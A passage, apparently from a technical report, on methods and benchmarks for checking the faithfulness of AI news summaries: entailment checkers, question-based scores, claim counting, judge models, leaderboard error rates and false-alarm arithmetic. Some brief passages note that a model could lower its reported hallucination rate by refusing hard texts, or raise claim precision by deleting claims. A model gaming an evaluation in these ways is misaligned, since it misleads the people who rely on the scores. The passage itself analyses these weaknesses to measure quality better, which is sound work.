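AlignScore, published in 2023, keeps SummaC's formula but compares each summary sentence with a larger piece of the article. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how AlignScore cuts the article into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), finds the chunk that best supports each summary sentence, and averages the scores. A short news story may fit into one or two chunks, so evidence from neighbouring sentences stays together. AlignScore's model was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including entailment, paraphrase and fact verification.

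AlignScore could still misjudge sentences because of small changes in spelling or punctuation. Given a text about Napoleon's marriage to Marie Louise, it gave 0.97 to a sentence that called her "Mari Louze". For a sentence about the height of the Blue Ridge Mountains, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when "2,000 ft" was changed to "2000 ft". Wang and colleagues reduced such failures by adding training examples with altered names and numbers. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found a related problem in longer texts, where rewording a summary without changing its meaning shifted the scores of both SummaC and AlignScore. AlignScore's scores dropped most on legal documents.

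*MiniCheck* (2024) trained a checker to handle scattered evidence. One example is a sentence saying that experts dispute airlines' claim that weather and labour problems are beyond the airlines' control. In the source transcript, the expert disputes this for labour but concedes it for weather. To see that the sentence is wrong, a checker has to consider the two problems separately and combine remarks from different speakers.

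To produce training cases of this kind, the researchers had GPT-3.5 split a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination, then a passage that included all the sentences, which gave a supported example. A new version of the passage with one of those sentences left out usually gave an unsupported example. A similar procedure started from real documents and removed one sentence at a time. The researchers trained small models on these 14,000 examples and 21,000 more from an existing entailment dataset. The models take a document and a sentence and return a value between 0 and 1, where a value above 0.5 counts as supported. Contradictions and unsupported additions get the same label, so the output doesn't show whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic.

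The largest MiniCheck model came within a point of GPT-4 on a benchmark of ten datasets, and checking the 13,000 test cases cost $0.24 instead of $107. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the comparison no longer shows how small checkers rank against the best judge models, though the difference in cost explains their appeal. MiniCheck's training recipe targets missing evidence but not hedges. The article contains everything in the lorry sentence except its certainty, so it is hard to predict whether MiniCheck would mark the sentence as supported.

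### Putting the same questions to both texts

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the article. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a score called QAGS on this idea. It has four steps:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. A model writes questions to which these are the answers, and the system keeps the 20 most probable.
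3. A second model answers each question twice, once from the article and once from the summary.
4. The system measures the word overlap between each pair of answers, using the same F1 as ROUGE, and averages the results.

One example is an article about a 2019 attack in London, in which Usman Khan stabbed several people at Fishmongers' Hall and a member of the public sprayed him with a fire extinguisher. In the summary, "Faisal Khan" attacked people in a Cambridge University building with a knife and a fire extinguisher. Questions about the attacker's name, the place and the weapons had different answers in the article and the summary. Unlike a single entailment score, these mismatches also show an editor which words to correct.

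The procedure uses three models or programs, and each can make errors. Wang and colleagues examined 400 questions about XSum summaries and found that the answering model failed on 32.5% of them when it used the article, even though the article might have contained the answer. In another 8%, both answers were right but were worded too differently for the overlap measure. For example, when asked where some mummified birds came from, the model answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. These answers score zero because they have no words in common.

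*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested alternatives for each step and kept the best combination. It uses the phrase chosen from the summary as the summary's answer, so the answering model only has to find the article's answer. If the summary says the Knicks beat the Bucks but the article says they beat the Rockets, the answers to "Who did the Knicks beat?" differ, and the score is low. A model trained on people's ratings of answers scores how well the two answers match, replacing word overlap. The system discards questions that can't be answered even from the summary, and gives zero to any that can't be answered from the article, since this often indicates an invented detail.

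A faithful sentence can also score zero. An article about the band Twisted Sister said the band would perform two shows, and the summary repeated this. The model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable from the article, so the sentence scored zero. If the system had forced the model to answer, it would have given the band's name, and the score would have been 0.80.

The choice of phrases to ask about also matters. QAFactEval did much worse when its questions were only about names, because the average summary contained only three names, compared with more than ten noun phrases. Questions about noun phrases still miss most of what a verb expresses, including its hedges. For the Harwick summary, the system might generate "What struck the bridge in March?" and "Who said a lorry struck the bridge?" The article and the summary would both give the answers "a lorry"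 and "police", so the sentence would get full marks. "Did a lorry strike the bridge?" would reveal the error, but a method that builds its questions from noun phrases would not be expected to generate it.

Questions taken from the summary can't reveal what it leaves out, so *QuestEval* (2021) also takes questions from the article and tries to answer them from the summary. A question about the vote would then show that the 6–3 result is missing. Later work keeps the procedure but replaces the specialised components. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), for example, uses a large language model to run it on news.

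### Counting supported claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores a text by the share of its claims that a trusted source supports. A model splits the text into claims, and each claim is checked against the source. Claims are scored separately because a sentence can be partly right. The paper found that an average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 separate facts, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. It tested biographies of people against Wikipedia, but a summary can be scored the same way against its article. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) made this substitution for texts that included BBC news articles, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each claim.

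Applied to a summary, the score is its claim precision:

claim precision = supported claims in the summary / all claims in the summary

The Harwick summary makes six claims and the article supports five, so its precision is 5/6, or 0.83. This assumes that the checker detects the missing hedge in the claim about the lorry. It is more likely to do so than the earlier methods because it checks that claim separately from the summary's three accurate sentences.

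Min and colleagues point out that their score measures precision but not recall, so a model that writes less may score higher. A second measure has to start from the article:

claim retention = article claims that the summary states correctly / all claims in the article

The summary correctly states five of the eight claims, so its retention is 5/8, or 0.63. Claim 5 doesn't count as retained because the summary mentions the lorry but misreports what the police said about it.

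The next table applies both formulas to this summary and to several variations.

| Summary | Claim precision | Claim retention |
|---|---|---|
| The six-claim summary | 5/6 | 5/8 |
| The same, with "may have" restored | 6/6 | 6/8 |
| The same, with the lorry sentence deleted | 5/5 | 5/8 |
| The same, with "The bridge opened in 1931" added | 5/7 | 5/8 |
| "No injuries were reported." | 1/1 | 1/8 |
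| "Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Street bridge, which police said a lorry may have struck in March." | 2/2 | 2/8 |

Precision alone would rank "No injuries were reported" above the six-claim summary, although it tells the reader almost nothing. Precision is also the same whether the lorry sentence is corrected or deleted. A system optimised only for precision can maximise it by cutting every claim that might be wrong. SummaC's example creates the same incentive, because deleting a sentence raised the score from 0.67 to 0.985. Retention is higher when the lorry sentence is corrected (6/8) than when it is deleted (5/8).

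Since summaries are meant to leave things out, retention is most useful for comparing summaries of similar length. It also doesn't measure whether the summary kept the right claims. The last row, the earlier example of a misleading omission, has a retention of 2/8, but a harmless summary that reported only the vote to close the bridge and the cost of repairs would have the same score.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their formula: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. None of these assumptions fits news well. The reason for the closure matters more to most readers than the ferry timetable, but each counts as one claim. The score also depends on how finely someone divides the summary into claims. If "cracks in two of its eight supports" becomes one claim about the number of cracked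 supports and another about the total, the same summary has a precision of 6/7 instead of 5/6.

The splitting model can also introduce errors. Suppose it shortens claim 5 to "A lorry struck the bridge in March" when listing the article's claims. The summary's sentence, which has the same mistake, now matches the list, and retention rises to 6/8. Anyone measuring retention should check the list of article claims by hand. Each list needs checking only once, because it is used for every summary of the same article.

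Splitting sentences into separate facts doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, checking each fact separately instead of the whole sentence raised GPT-4's average accuracy by only 0.3 points while doubling its cost, and lowered the accuracy of the largest MiniCheck model by 1.4 points. The main benefit of splitting is that it shows which claim is wrong.

### Giving a judge model a rubric

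The most flexible method is to have a language model act as a judge, using the article, the summary and a set of written criteria. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask the judge to rate clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 5, explain each rating in one or two sentences, and cite evidence from the summary. A judge might give the Harwick summary 4 for accuracy and explain that the police were less certain than the summary suggests. The explanation would be more useful to an editor than the number, because many faults could produce a 4.

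The rating depends on how the criteria are worded. Nguyen and colleagues define accuracy with the question "Does the summary contain the same information as the original document?" Read literally, this question also covers omissions, so a judge could lower both the accuracy and coverage ratings because the 6–3 vote is missing. *Averaging Bias* avoids this overlap by requiring the source to directly support every claim, which would also make the lost hedge a clear failure.

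Some prompts ask the judge to choose between two summaries instead. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) used a prompt that asked a small OpenAI model which summary better covered the main points of a news article. The model tended to reject both as not informative enough. The researchers then told it to pick the more faithful summary whenever neither was good. The resulting preferences can reflect coverage in some cases and faithfulness in others.

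Several judges can rate the same summary, and the rule for combining their ratings affects which errors show up in the final score. Nguyen and colleagues tried an average, a majority vote and a "leader", an additional model that reads all the ratings and explanations before deciding. Suppose three judges rate the Harwick summary's accuracy 5, 5 and 4, and only the third notices the missing hedge. The average of 4.67 reflects the error slightly, while the majority vote of 5 doesn't reflect it at all. The leader could still take the third judge's explanation into account.

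A judge may detect the loss of some kinds of hedge better than others. In *Manufactured Confidence*, models had to decide whether to grant someone access based on a stored note that was false but hedged. In the main comparison, they granted it in at most 13% of trials when the note said "probably", "may" or "might", but in 68% to 81% when it said "reportedly". A smaller open model granted access at a high rate whatever the hedge. These results suggest that a capable judge would notice the loss of "may have" more readily than the loss of "reportedly", although the experiment did not test summary checking.

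No single checker had become standard by 2026. Nguyen and colleagues found that specialised checkers and judge models both matched human judgments far better than word overlap did, in a comparison of 14 metrics and several judge models across seven datasets. General models now do much of the checking, and they are tested on the datasets once used to test SummaC. *Thomson* (2026), on the continued training of frontier models, includes 1,650 items from these datasets in its evaluations and has the model answer yes or no to whether the article directly supports the summary.

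Other systems split a summary into claims and have several models judge each one. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) use one model to extract up to ten claims from a news summary, then have GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat decide whether the evidence contradicts each claim. The evidence includes Wikipedia and web pages as well as the article, so the system partly tests whether claims are factually true, and a correct detail missing from the article, such as Juncker's title, could pass.

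The scoring could also miss the lost hedge. The extraction prompt emphasises names, dates, numbers, events, locations and organisations, but has no instruction about how certain a claim is. Even if the lorry claim reached the judges with its wording intact, they would check for contradictions, and a statement that a lorry struck the bridge doesn't contradict a police remark that one may have.

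## Error rates of current models, and how far the scores can be trusted

The best-known error rates for AI summaries come from a leaderboard that Vectara, a company selling tools to detect and correct unsupported claims, has published since 2023. It ranks models by "hallucination", the usual term for content that the source does not support. Each model is instructed to summarise a text in under 20% of its length, using only the information in the text and inferring nothing. Vectara's own checker, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with one invented detail counts the same as one with five.

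### Summarising a supplied text

The first version of the leaderboard used about 1,000 texts from sources such as BBC News, CNN, the Daily Mail and Wikipedia. Most were short, with a median length of about 217 words (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). Eventually the best models had similar scores, and Vectara replaced the texts with 7,731 harder ones of up to 32,000 tokens. The new texts cover politics, sport, law, medicine, finance and other fields. About half are complex, including an extract from a technical manual on how a device selects its boot mode.

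Error rates rose on the new texts. At the launch in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. These models were current a year ago, and their makers have since released newer ones.

One possible reason the stronger models did worse is the ban on inference, since a model breaks the rules if it works out something correct that the text doesn't state. Another is that the models wrote summaries of different lengths, and a longer summary gives the model more chances to make an error and the checker more chances to flag one wrongly. The rate also excludes texts that a model refused to summarise, so a model could improve its rate by refusing the hardest ones. For this reason, Vectara also publishes the share of texts each model answered,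 and limited its chart of the 25 best models to those that answered at least 95%.

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, built a second leaderboard around a stronger checker called FaithJudge. It uses OpenAI's o3-mini-high as the judge and gives that model other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the errors. The table gives FaithJudge's results for some of the models on two sets of articles.

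| Model | Flagged on FaithBench articles | Flagged on RAGTruth articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 18 of 72 (25%) | 14 of 150 (9%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21 of 72 (29%) | 10 of 150 (7%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 of 72 (39%) | 22 of 150 (15%) |
| GPT-4o | 29 of 72 (40%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 of 72 (44%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |

Each model's error rate is roughly three to four times as high on FaithBench as on RAGTruth, with the same judge scoring both. FaithBench uses articles on which earlier checkers had often disagreed. The RAGTruth set is also harder than average, because the researchers removed articles that no model had got wrong in the original data. Neither column therefore gives an editor the error rate to expect on ordinary news stories.

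A more recent figure for news alone looks far worse. Park and colleagues' judges found unwarranted additions in 41.7% of summaries, though this is a rough average that also counts added judgements. There is no agreed error rate for current models summarising news, and published figures range from a few per cent to over 40%, depending on the texts, the judge and what counts as an error.

The unit of counting matters as well. If a share c of a model's claims is unsupported, and errors fall on claims independently, the share of summaries with at least one error is:

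share of faulty summaries = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

where n is the number of claims in a summary. For a six-claim summary like the Harwick one, an error rate of 2% per claim means that 11% of summaries contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure, but a rate per summary will still usually look much worse than a rate per claim for the same output.

### Assistants that answer questions about the news

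The most widely publicized figures concern a different task, in which an AI assistant finds its own sources to answer a question about the news. In a study published in February 2025, BBC journalists put 100 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and judged that 51% of the answers had significant problems. Factual errors were introduced in 19% of the answers that cited BBC content. Some 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles had been altered or did not appear in the article cited.

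A larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC followed in October 2025, with 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries. Their journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 31% of answers had serious ones, such as missing or misleading attributions. Major accuracy problems affected 20% of answers.

None of these percentages is an error rate for summarisation, because an assistant can also fail by retrieving an old article, citing the wrong page or finding nothing relevant. A model that only summarises an article it is given can't make those mistakes. Even the 20% for accuracy includes outdated answers, like the one that named Francis as Pope after his death.

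Both studies used assistants that their makers have since updated, and the second tested the free versions, which often run weaker models than the paid ones. Neither had journalists answer the same questions under the same conditions, so the results don't show whether a person would have done better. They show what the public received at the time.

Error rates for people doing the closest comparable task, writing a short summary of a given article, are hard to find. *Averaging Bias* gives a partial figure for HaluEval, a benchmark that treats the original CNN and Daily Mail summaries as faithful. Five judge models all flagged at least one sentence in 14% of the summaries labelled faithful. A person then checked 27 of the flagged sentences and agreed that 24 had no support in the article. But the errors were often website boilerplate that had leaked into the data, so 14% is not the journalists'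 error rate. The 76.9% that Maynez and colleagues found for BBC introductions is not an error rate for journalists either, because it includes facts that the journalists hadn't repeated later in the article.

Lists of incidents don't provide an error rate, because nobody counts the summaries that were faithful. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) records that the New York Times printed a quotation that the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre had never spoken. It was an AI-generated summary of his views. The case shows how an unfaithful summary can get past editors.

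### One claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above its search results, fall between the two tasks. They involve retrieval, but a checker can compare their claims with the pages they cite. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They used a model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages.

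| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No retrieved text addresses it | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to the headline figure of 11.0%, or about one claim in nine, but the problems they count differ a good deal in seriousness. One overview made a plain error when it stated that the Artemis II mission "orbits the Moon", because the cited pages described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The writer of a summary bears little blame for an "ambiguous" case in which the overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, as Netflix did, while the Hollywood Reporter gave 2023.

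The largest group is also the least certain, because the researchers did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and similar sites. The first three alone supplied nearly 13% of all citations. If a claim came from a cited video, the checker would have found no support for it. Paywalls caused the same problem on a smaller scale. The 2.7% of claims that a page contradicts are therefore the firmest evidence of unfaithful writing, and the 11.0% figure may be too high.

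The 11.0% total may also be too low. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 of each type, and disagreed with only two, both of which were "clear" or "vague" verdicts that they found too generous. These two types make up 89% of all claims but only 40 of the reviewed verdicts. If both claims were really unsupported, and the error rate was the same across all claims of these two types, the total would rise to about 15.5%. The splitting step also missed 273 facts in 100 overviews, and nobody checked whether those were supported.

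More than a third of the overviews answered searches about sport, and only 162 concerned politics, so the study provides little evidence about hard news. Its most useful result for summarisation is that how faithfully the overviews reported their sources was largely independent of how credible those sources were, so giving a model better sources won't by itself make it report them faithfully.

### How closely scores follow human ratings

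All these rates depend on a checker. One way to test a checker is to see whether it ranks summaries in the same order as people do. Nguyen and colleagues did this in their comparison of metrics and judge models, whose seven datasets cover news, Reddit posts, scientific papers, government reports and patents. They report a correlation written τ (tau), which in its basic form considers every pair of items that both rankings order:

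τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means one ranking reverses the other. At τ = 0.62, the two rankings agree on 81% of pairs. The table shows how well various scores matched human ratings of accuracy on the three news datasets.

| Score | SummEval | QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail | QAGS, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
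| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| QuestEval | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| One judge model (32 billion parameters) | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Majority vote of three judge models | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

On XSum, where systems rewrite heavily and often add material, word overlap had no relation to accuracy. The judge models did much better there, and at least as well elsewhere. Their lead on the CNN/Daily Mail set is smaller than the paper's summary table suggests. In that table, the majority vote beats the best conventional metric by 0.17, but the full results include a version of BARTScore (which measures how probable the summary is given the article) that scored 0.57, and the majority vote beats it by only 0.08.

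A metric with a high correlation on SummEval may still be useless for deciding whether a particular summary is safe to publish. SummEval contains summaries from 23 systems, and the significance levels suggest that the correlations compare the systems' average scores, so a high value may show only that the metric ranks systems reasonably well. Each QAGS set contains summaries from a single system, so a metric has to distinguish individual summaries, which is much harder and is what an editor needs.

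Judge models did worse on long documents. For accuracy on scientific papers, their majority vote reached 0.40, compared with 0.70 for SummaC-Conv. For coverage of government reports, their ratings were almost unrelated to people's. But the judges were small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, already old by 2026, so this result may not hold for the strongest current models.

### Benchmarks that expose weak checkers

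A stricter test is whether a checker labels each summary correctly. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries the checker flags and the share of good ones it passes. A checker that flags everything, passes everything or guesses at random scores 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because a checker that passed every summary would score 98% on a set in which 2% were bad.

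Tamber and colleagues compared checkers on four datasets. The part of AggreFact they used contains summaries by older systems such as BART. RAGTruth and FaithBench contain language models' summaries of articles, and TofuEval contains summaries of meetings. The figures are balanced accuracies for checking a whole summary at once.

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
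| AlignScore (large) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini-high as judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

AlignScore works tolerably on the older summaries but is close to guessing on FaithBench. This is partly because FaithBench selects articles on which checkers, including HHEM and GPT-4o, disagreed. But AlignScore was not one of those checkers, and it did almost as badly on RAGTruth, so errors by newer models seem to be harder for it to find. Splitting summaries into claims before checking them raised AlignScore's average over the four datasets from 58.3% to 65.2%. GPT-4o did better on whole summaries than on separate claims, though the prompts differed.

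HHEM-2.1-Open is the public version of the checker used for Vectara's leaderboard. The commercial version may be better, but the public one produced the earlier rankings. Those rankings ordered 16 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten FaithBench models differently from the human annotators. FaithJudge's ranking differed from the annotators' on six pairs.

FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the best ordinary prompt. The gain comes from annotated examples. For each summary, the judge also receives the other nine summaries of the same article with their errors marked, which show where models tend to go wrong on that text. This makes the method unsuitable for new articles, which have no annotated summaries yet.

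In SummEdits, another benchmark, the faithful and unfaithful versions of a summary differ only by a small edit, according to Xie and Ni. Changing "close" to "demolish" in the Harwick summary would be one such edit. A checker that relies on general resemblance will fail because both versions resemble the article equally well. The test's weakness is that someone chose the edits, so a checker could learn to catch swapped words and still miss a lost attribution or the misleading emphasis that claim checks tend to overlook.

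### Errors in the human labels

Every figure in the last two tables treats human judgement as correct, but the error rate depends on what counts as an error. Of the 750 summaries in FaithBench, annotators labelled 396 as containing unwanted errors, 67 as questionable, 84 as containing only benign additions, and 203 as consistent. The share of unfaithful summaries is 53% if only unwanted errors count, and 73% if questionable and benign cases count too. The annotators also agreed poorly about the questionable and benign cases. FaithJudge's balanced accuracy falls from 84.0% to 77.6% when the test includes these cases and treats them as errors.

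People also miss errors. Under the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but *Averaging Bias* presents evidence that annotators often accept a summary when most of it is right. In the Harwick summary, one of the four sentences is wrong. The strict rule gives the summary its lowest sentence score, 0. An annotator who forms a general impression may well pass it, since that impression is closer to the average score, 0.75.

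To test this, the researchers had five open models label each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then compared the lowest and the average label with the human verdict on the whole summary. On HaluEval and on AggreFact-Other, which covers texts from outside CNN and the Daily Mail, the average matched the human verdicts better than the lowest label did for all five models. On the other two, it did so for three of the five.

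Judges' mistakes could produce such a pattern, because the lowest label is very sensitive to them. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence in ten, it will flag at least one sentence in 57% of perfectly faithful eight-sentence summaries, but the average will barely change. The researchers therefore labelled 492 sentences by hand, measured each judge's error rate, and calculated how high it could be before the comparison became invalid. All five judges' error rates were within the limit.

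They also looked for individual labelling mistakes in summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five judges flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm (a benchmark of longer summaries), 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other. A person reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences across the four benchmarks and found 61 unfaithful.

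Both AggreFact sets are part of LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark used to evaluate MiniCheck. The benchmark ranks checkers by how well they agree with its labels, so where the labels are too lenient, a checker that misses the same errors can rank above a stricter one that finds them.

### Judges that differ in strictness

A judge model may score summaries by its own model family too highly, because the two models write in similar ways and miss the same errors. Xie and Ni tried to avoid this by using judges from two companies and a writer from a third. Tamber and colleagues checked for the problem directly by having three models judge one another's 511 responses, which included answers to questions and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

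| Writer | Flagged by o3-mini-high | Flagged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Flagged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

The three models show little sign of favouring their own responses when they act as judges. Gemini flagged slightly more of its own responses than of o3-mini-high's, and o3-mini-high ranked Gemini above itself. All three ranked Llama last. Three models are too few to rule out favouritism, but the judges' differences in strictness are much larger than any favouritism seen here. For the same responses, Gemini's error rate is 6% by its own count, 10% by o3-mini-high's and 14% by Llama's. Readers therefore can't tell which of two models is more faithful by comparing published rates from different judges.

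Combining judges sometimes improves accuracy. On the RAGTruth summaries, a majority vote of the three judges had a balanced accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 84.9% for the best single judge. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, o3-mini-high alone did better than the majority vote.

### How false alarms swamp a 2% error rate

Even a good checker becomes unreliable when errors are rare. On FaithBench, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors, or 81.3%. It also flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones, a false-alarm rate of 13.3%. Suppose that a newsroom uses a checker with these rates on 1,000 summaries, of which 2% are really unfaithful:

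- Of the 20 bad summaries, it flags 0.813 × 20, or about 16.
- Of the 980 good summaries, it flags 0.133 × 980, or about 130.

The checker reports an error rate of 14.7%, more than seven times the true rate, and only 11% of its flags are correct. It would report a rate of 13.3% even for a model that never made an error.

FaithBench is unusually difficult, so false alarms should be rarer on ordinary news. Some of the 27 false alarms may also be real errors that the annotators missed, since Tamber and colleagues noticed mistakes in the labels. The next table varies only the false-alarm rate.

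| False-alarm rate | Bad summaries flagged | Good summaries flagged | Reported error rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 10 | 2.6% | 62% |
| 5% | 16 | 49 | 6.5% | 25% |
| 13.3% | 16 | 130 | 14.7% | 11% |

In principle, anyone who knows how the checker performs can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of bad summaries caught − false-alarm rate)

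For the newsroom, the formula gives a true rate of (0.147 − 0.133) / (0.813 − 0.133), or 2%. But the false-alarm rate is an estimate from 203 summaries, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 18%. At 9%, the reported 14.7% would imply a true rate of about 8%. At 18%, the formula gives a negative number. The 2% estimate is therefore unreliable, because the correction can't distinguish a true rate of 0% from one of 8%.

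On Vectara's leaderboard, the checker flagged 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, so at most 3.3% of the summaries can be false alarms. Most of those flags could still be wrong, or most could be right while the checker missed as many unfaithful summaries as it flagged. To find out, people would have to read samples of both the flagged and the passed summaries.

Comparing the rates one checker reports for two sets of summaries is safer than trusting either rate alone, because a constant false-alarm rate affects both. But if the true error rate doubled from 2% to 4% after a rewrite, the newsroom's checker would report a rise only from 14.7% to 16.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level, the newsroom would need about 11,000 summaries from before the rewrite and 11,000 different ones from after it. With a perfect checker, about 1,100 of each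 would be enough. The false-alarm rate may also change after a rewrite, because rewording alone can shift the scores of checkers such as SummaC and AlignScore.

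## Tracking claims from one version to the next

A summary can change a good deal without changing its scores. Suppose an editor adds the 6–3 vote to the six-claim Harwick summary and cuts the reason for the closure to make room. Claim precision stays at 5/6 and claim retention at 5/8, even though a minor detail has replaced the main explanation. Measuring drift therefore requires following each claim through all the versions.

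### A record for every claim

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the article's claims once, and check the list by hand.
2. For each version, mark every claim on the list as kept, altered or dropped. If a version correctly states a claim that the previous version had altered or dropped, mark it as restored.
3. If a version makes a claim that has no counterpart on the list, add a row for it. Record the version in which it first appears and any later versions that repeat it.
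4. Work out each version's precision and retention from the marks.

The table tracks the claims across three versions of the Harwick summary. Version 1 is the six-claim summary. Version 2 drops the repair cost and adds the sentence "The lorry cracked the supports." Version 3 replaces the sentence about the ferries with "The ferry operator's two extra services also led to the closure", which reverses claim 7.

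| Claim | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Council voted on Tuesday to close the bridge | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2. The vote was 6–3 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| 3. Engineers had found cracks in two of eight supports | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 4. The cracks were the reason for the closure | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 5. Police said a lorry may have struck the bridge | Altered ("may have" lost) | Altered | Altered |
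| 6. Repairs will cost an expected £4.1 million | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| 7. The closure led to two extra ferry services | Kept | Kept | Altered (cause and effect reversed) |
| 8. No injuries | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Added: the lorry cracked the supports | – | First appears | Repeated |
| **Claim precision** | 5/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 |
| **Claim retention** | 5/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 |

By version 3, five of the article's eight claims are missing or wrong. Three of them were already missing or wrong in version 1, so the revisions account for only two of the five. Counting only the claims that version 1 got right also separates later drift from the first draft's losses. Three of those five claims are still right in version 3.

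*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) reports this kind of survival rate alongside the final score. Language models passed on briefs containing twelve known facts six times in a row, using one of five formats. With a fixed template, a small model had 80% of the facts right after the first step, and 94% of those were still right after the sixth. With ordinary prose and an instruction to convey every fact exactly, it started at 96% and ended at 82%. The template led to less drift, but it finished at about 75%, so the prose was still more accurate at the end.

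Recording where an error first appears is useful because later versions tend to repeat it. When Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step, the wrong name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format.

The mark "altered" covers very different faults, and some researchers divide it into narrower categories. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the claims in 77 paragraphs from computer science papers. After other models rewrote the paragraphs, the first model marked each claim as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. The lorry claim in the Harwick summary would count as strengthened. "Retracted" means that the rewrite explicitly denies the claim as originally made, or states that nobody has shown it.

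In one experiment, models reviewed and revised a paragraph three times, and the researchers compared every round with the authors' original. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra had retracted 25.3% of the authors' claims after the first round but 17.4% after the third. A record of each claim would show whether the later rounds restored the retracted claims, softened them or left them out, which these totals don't show.

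Mistakes in marking the claims make such a record less reliable, though. Liao and colleagues tried two other models as trackers, and both also attributed the most retractions to GPT-6-astra but agreed less about which claims it had retracted. Random mistakes are a particular problem because they look like changes. Suppose a checker labels each claim correct or incorrect and gets 5% of the labels wrong, independently in each version. It will give an unchanged claim different labels in two successive versions 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). With eight claims, that makes about three false changes in every four revisions. Marking all the versions side by side helps, as does reusing a label wherever the wording hasn't changed.

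### How small steps hide a large change

The Harwick table compares each version only with the article, but a version can also be compared with the one before it. Version 1 takes five of its six claims correctly from the article, and versions 2 and 3 each take five of their six from the previous version. Someone who checked each version only against the text before it would report 5/6 every time, even though precision against the article fell from 5/6 to 3/6.

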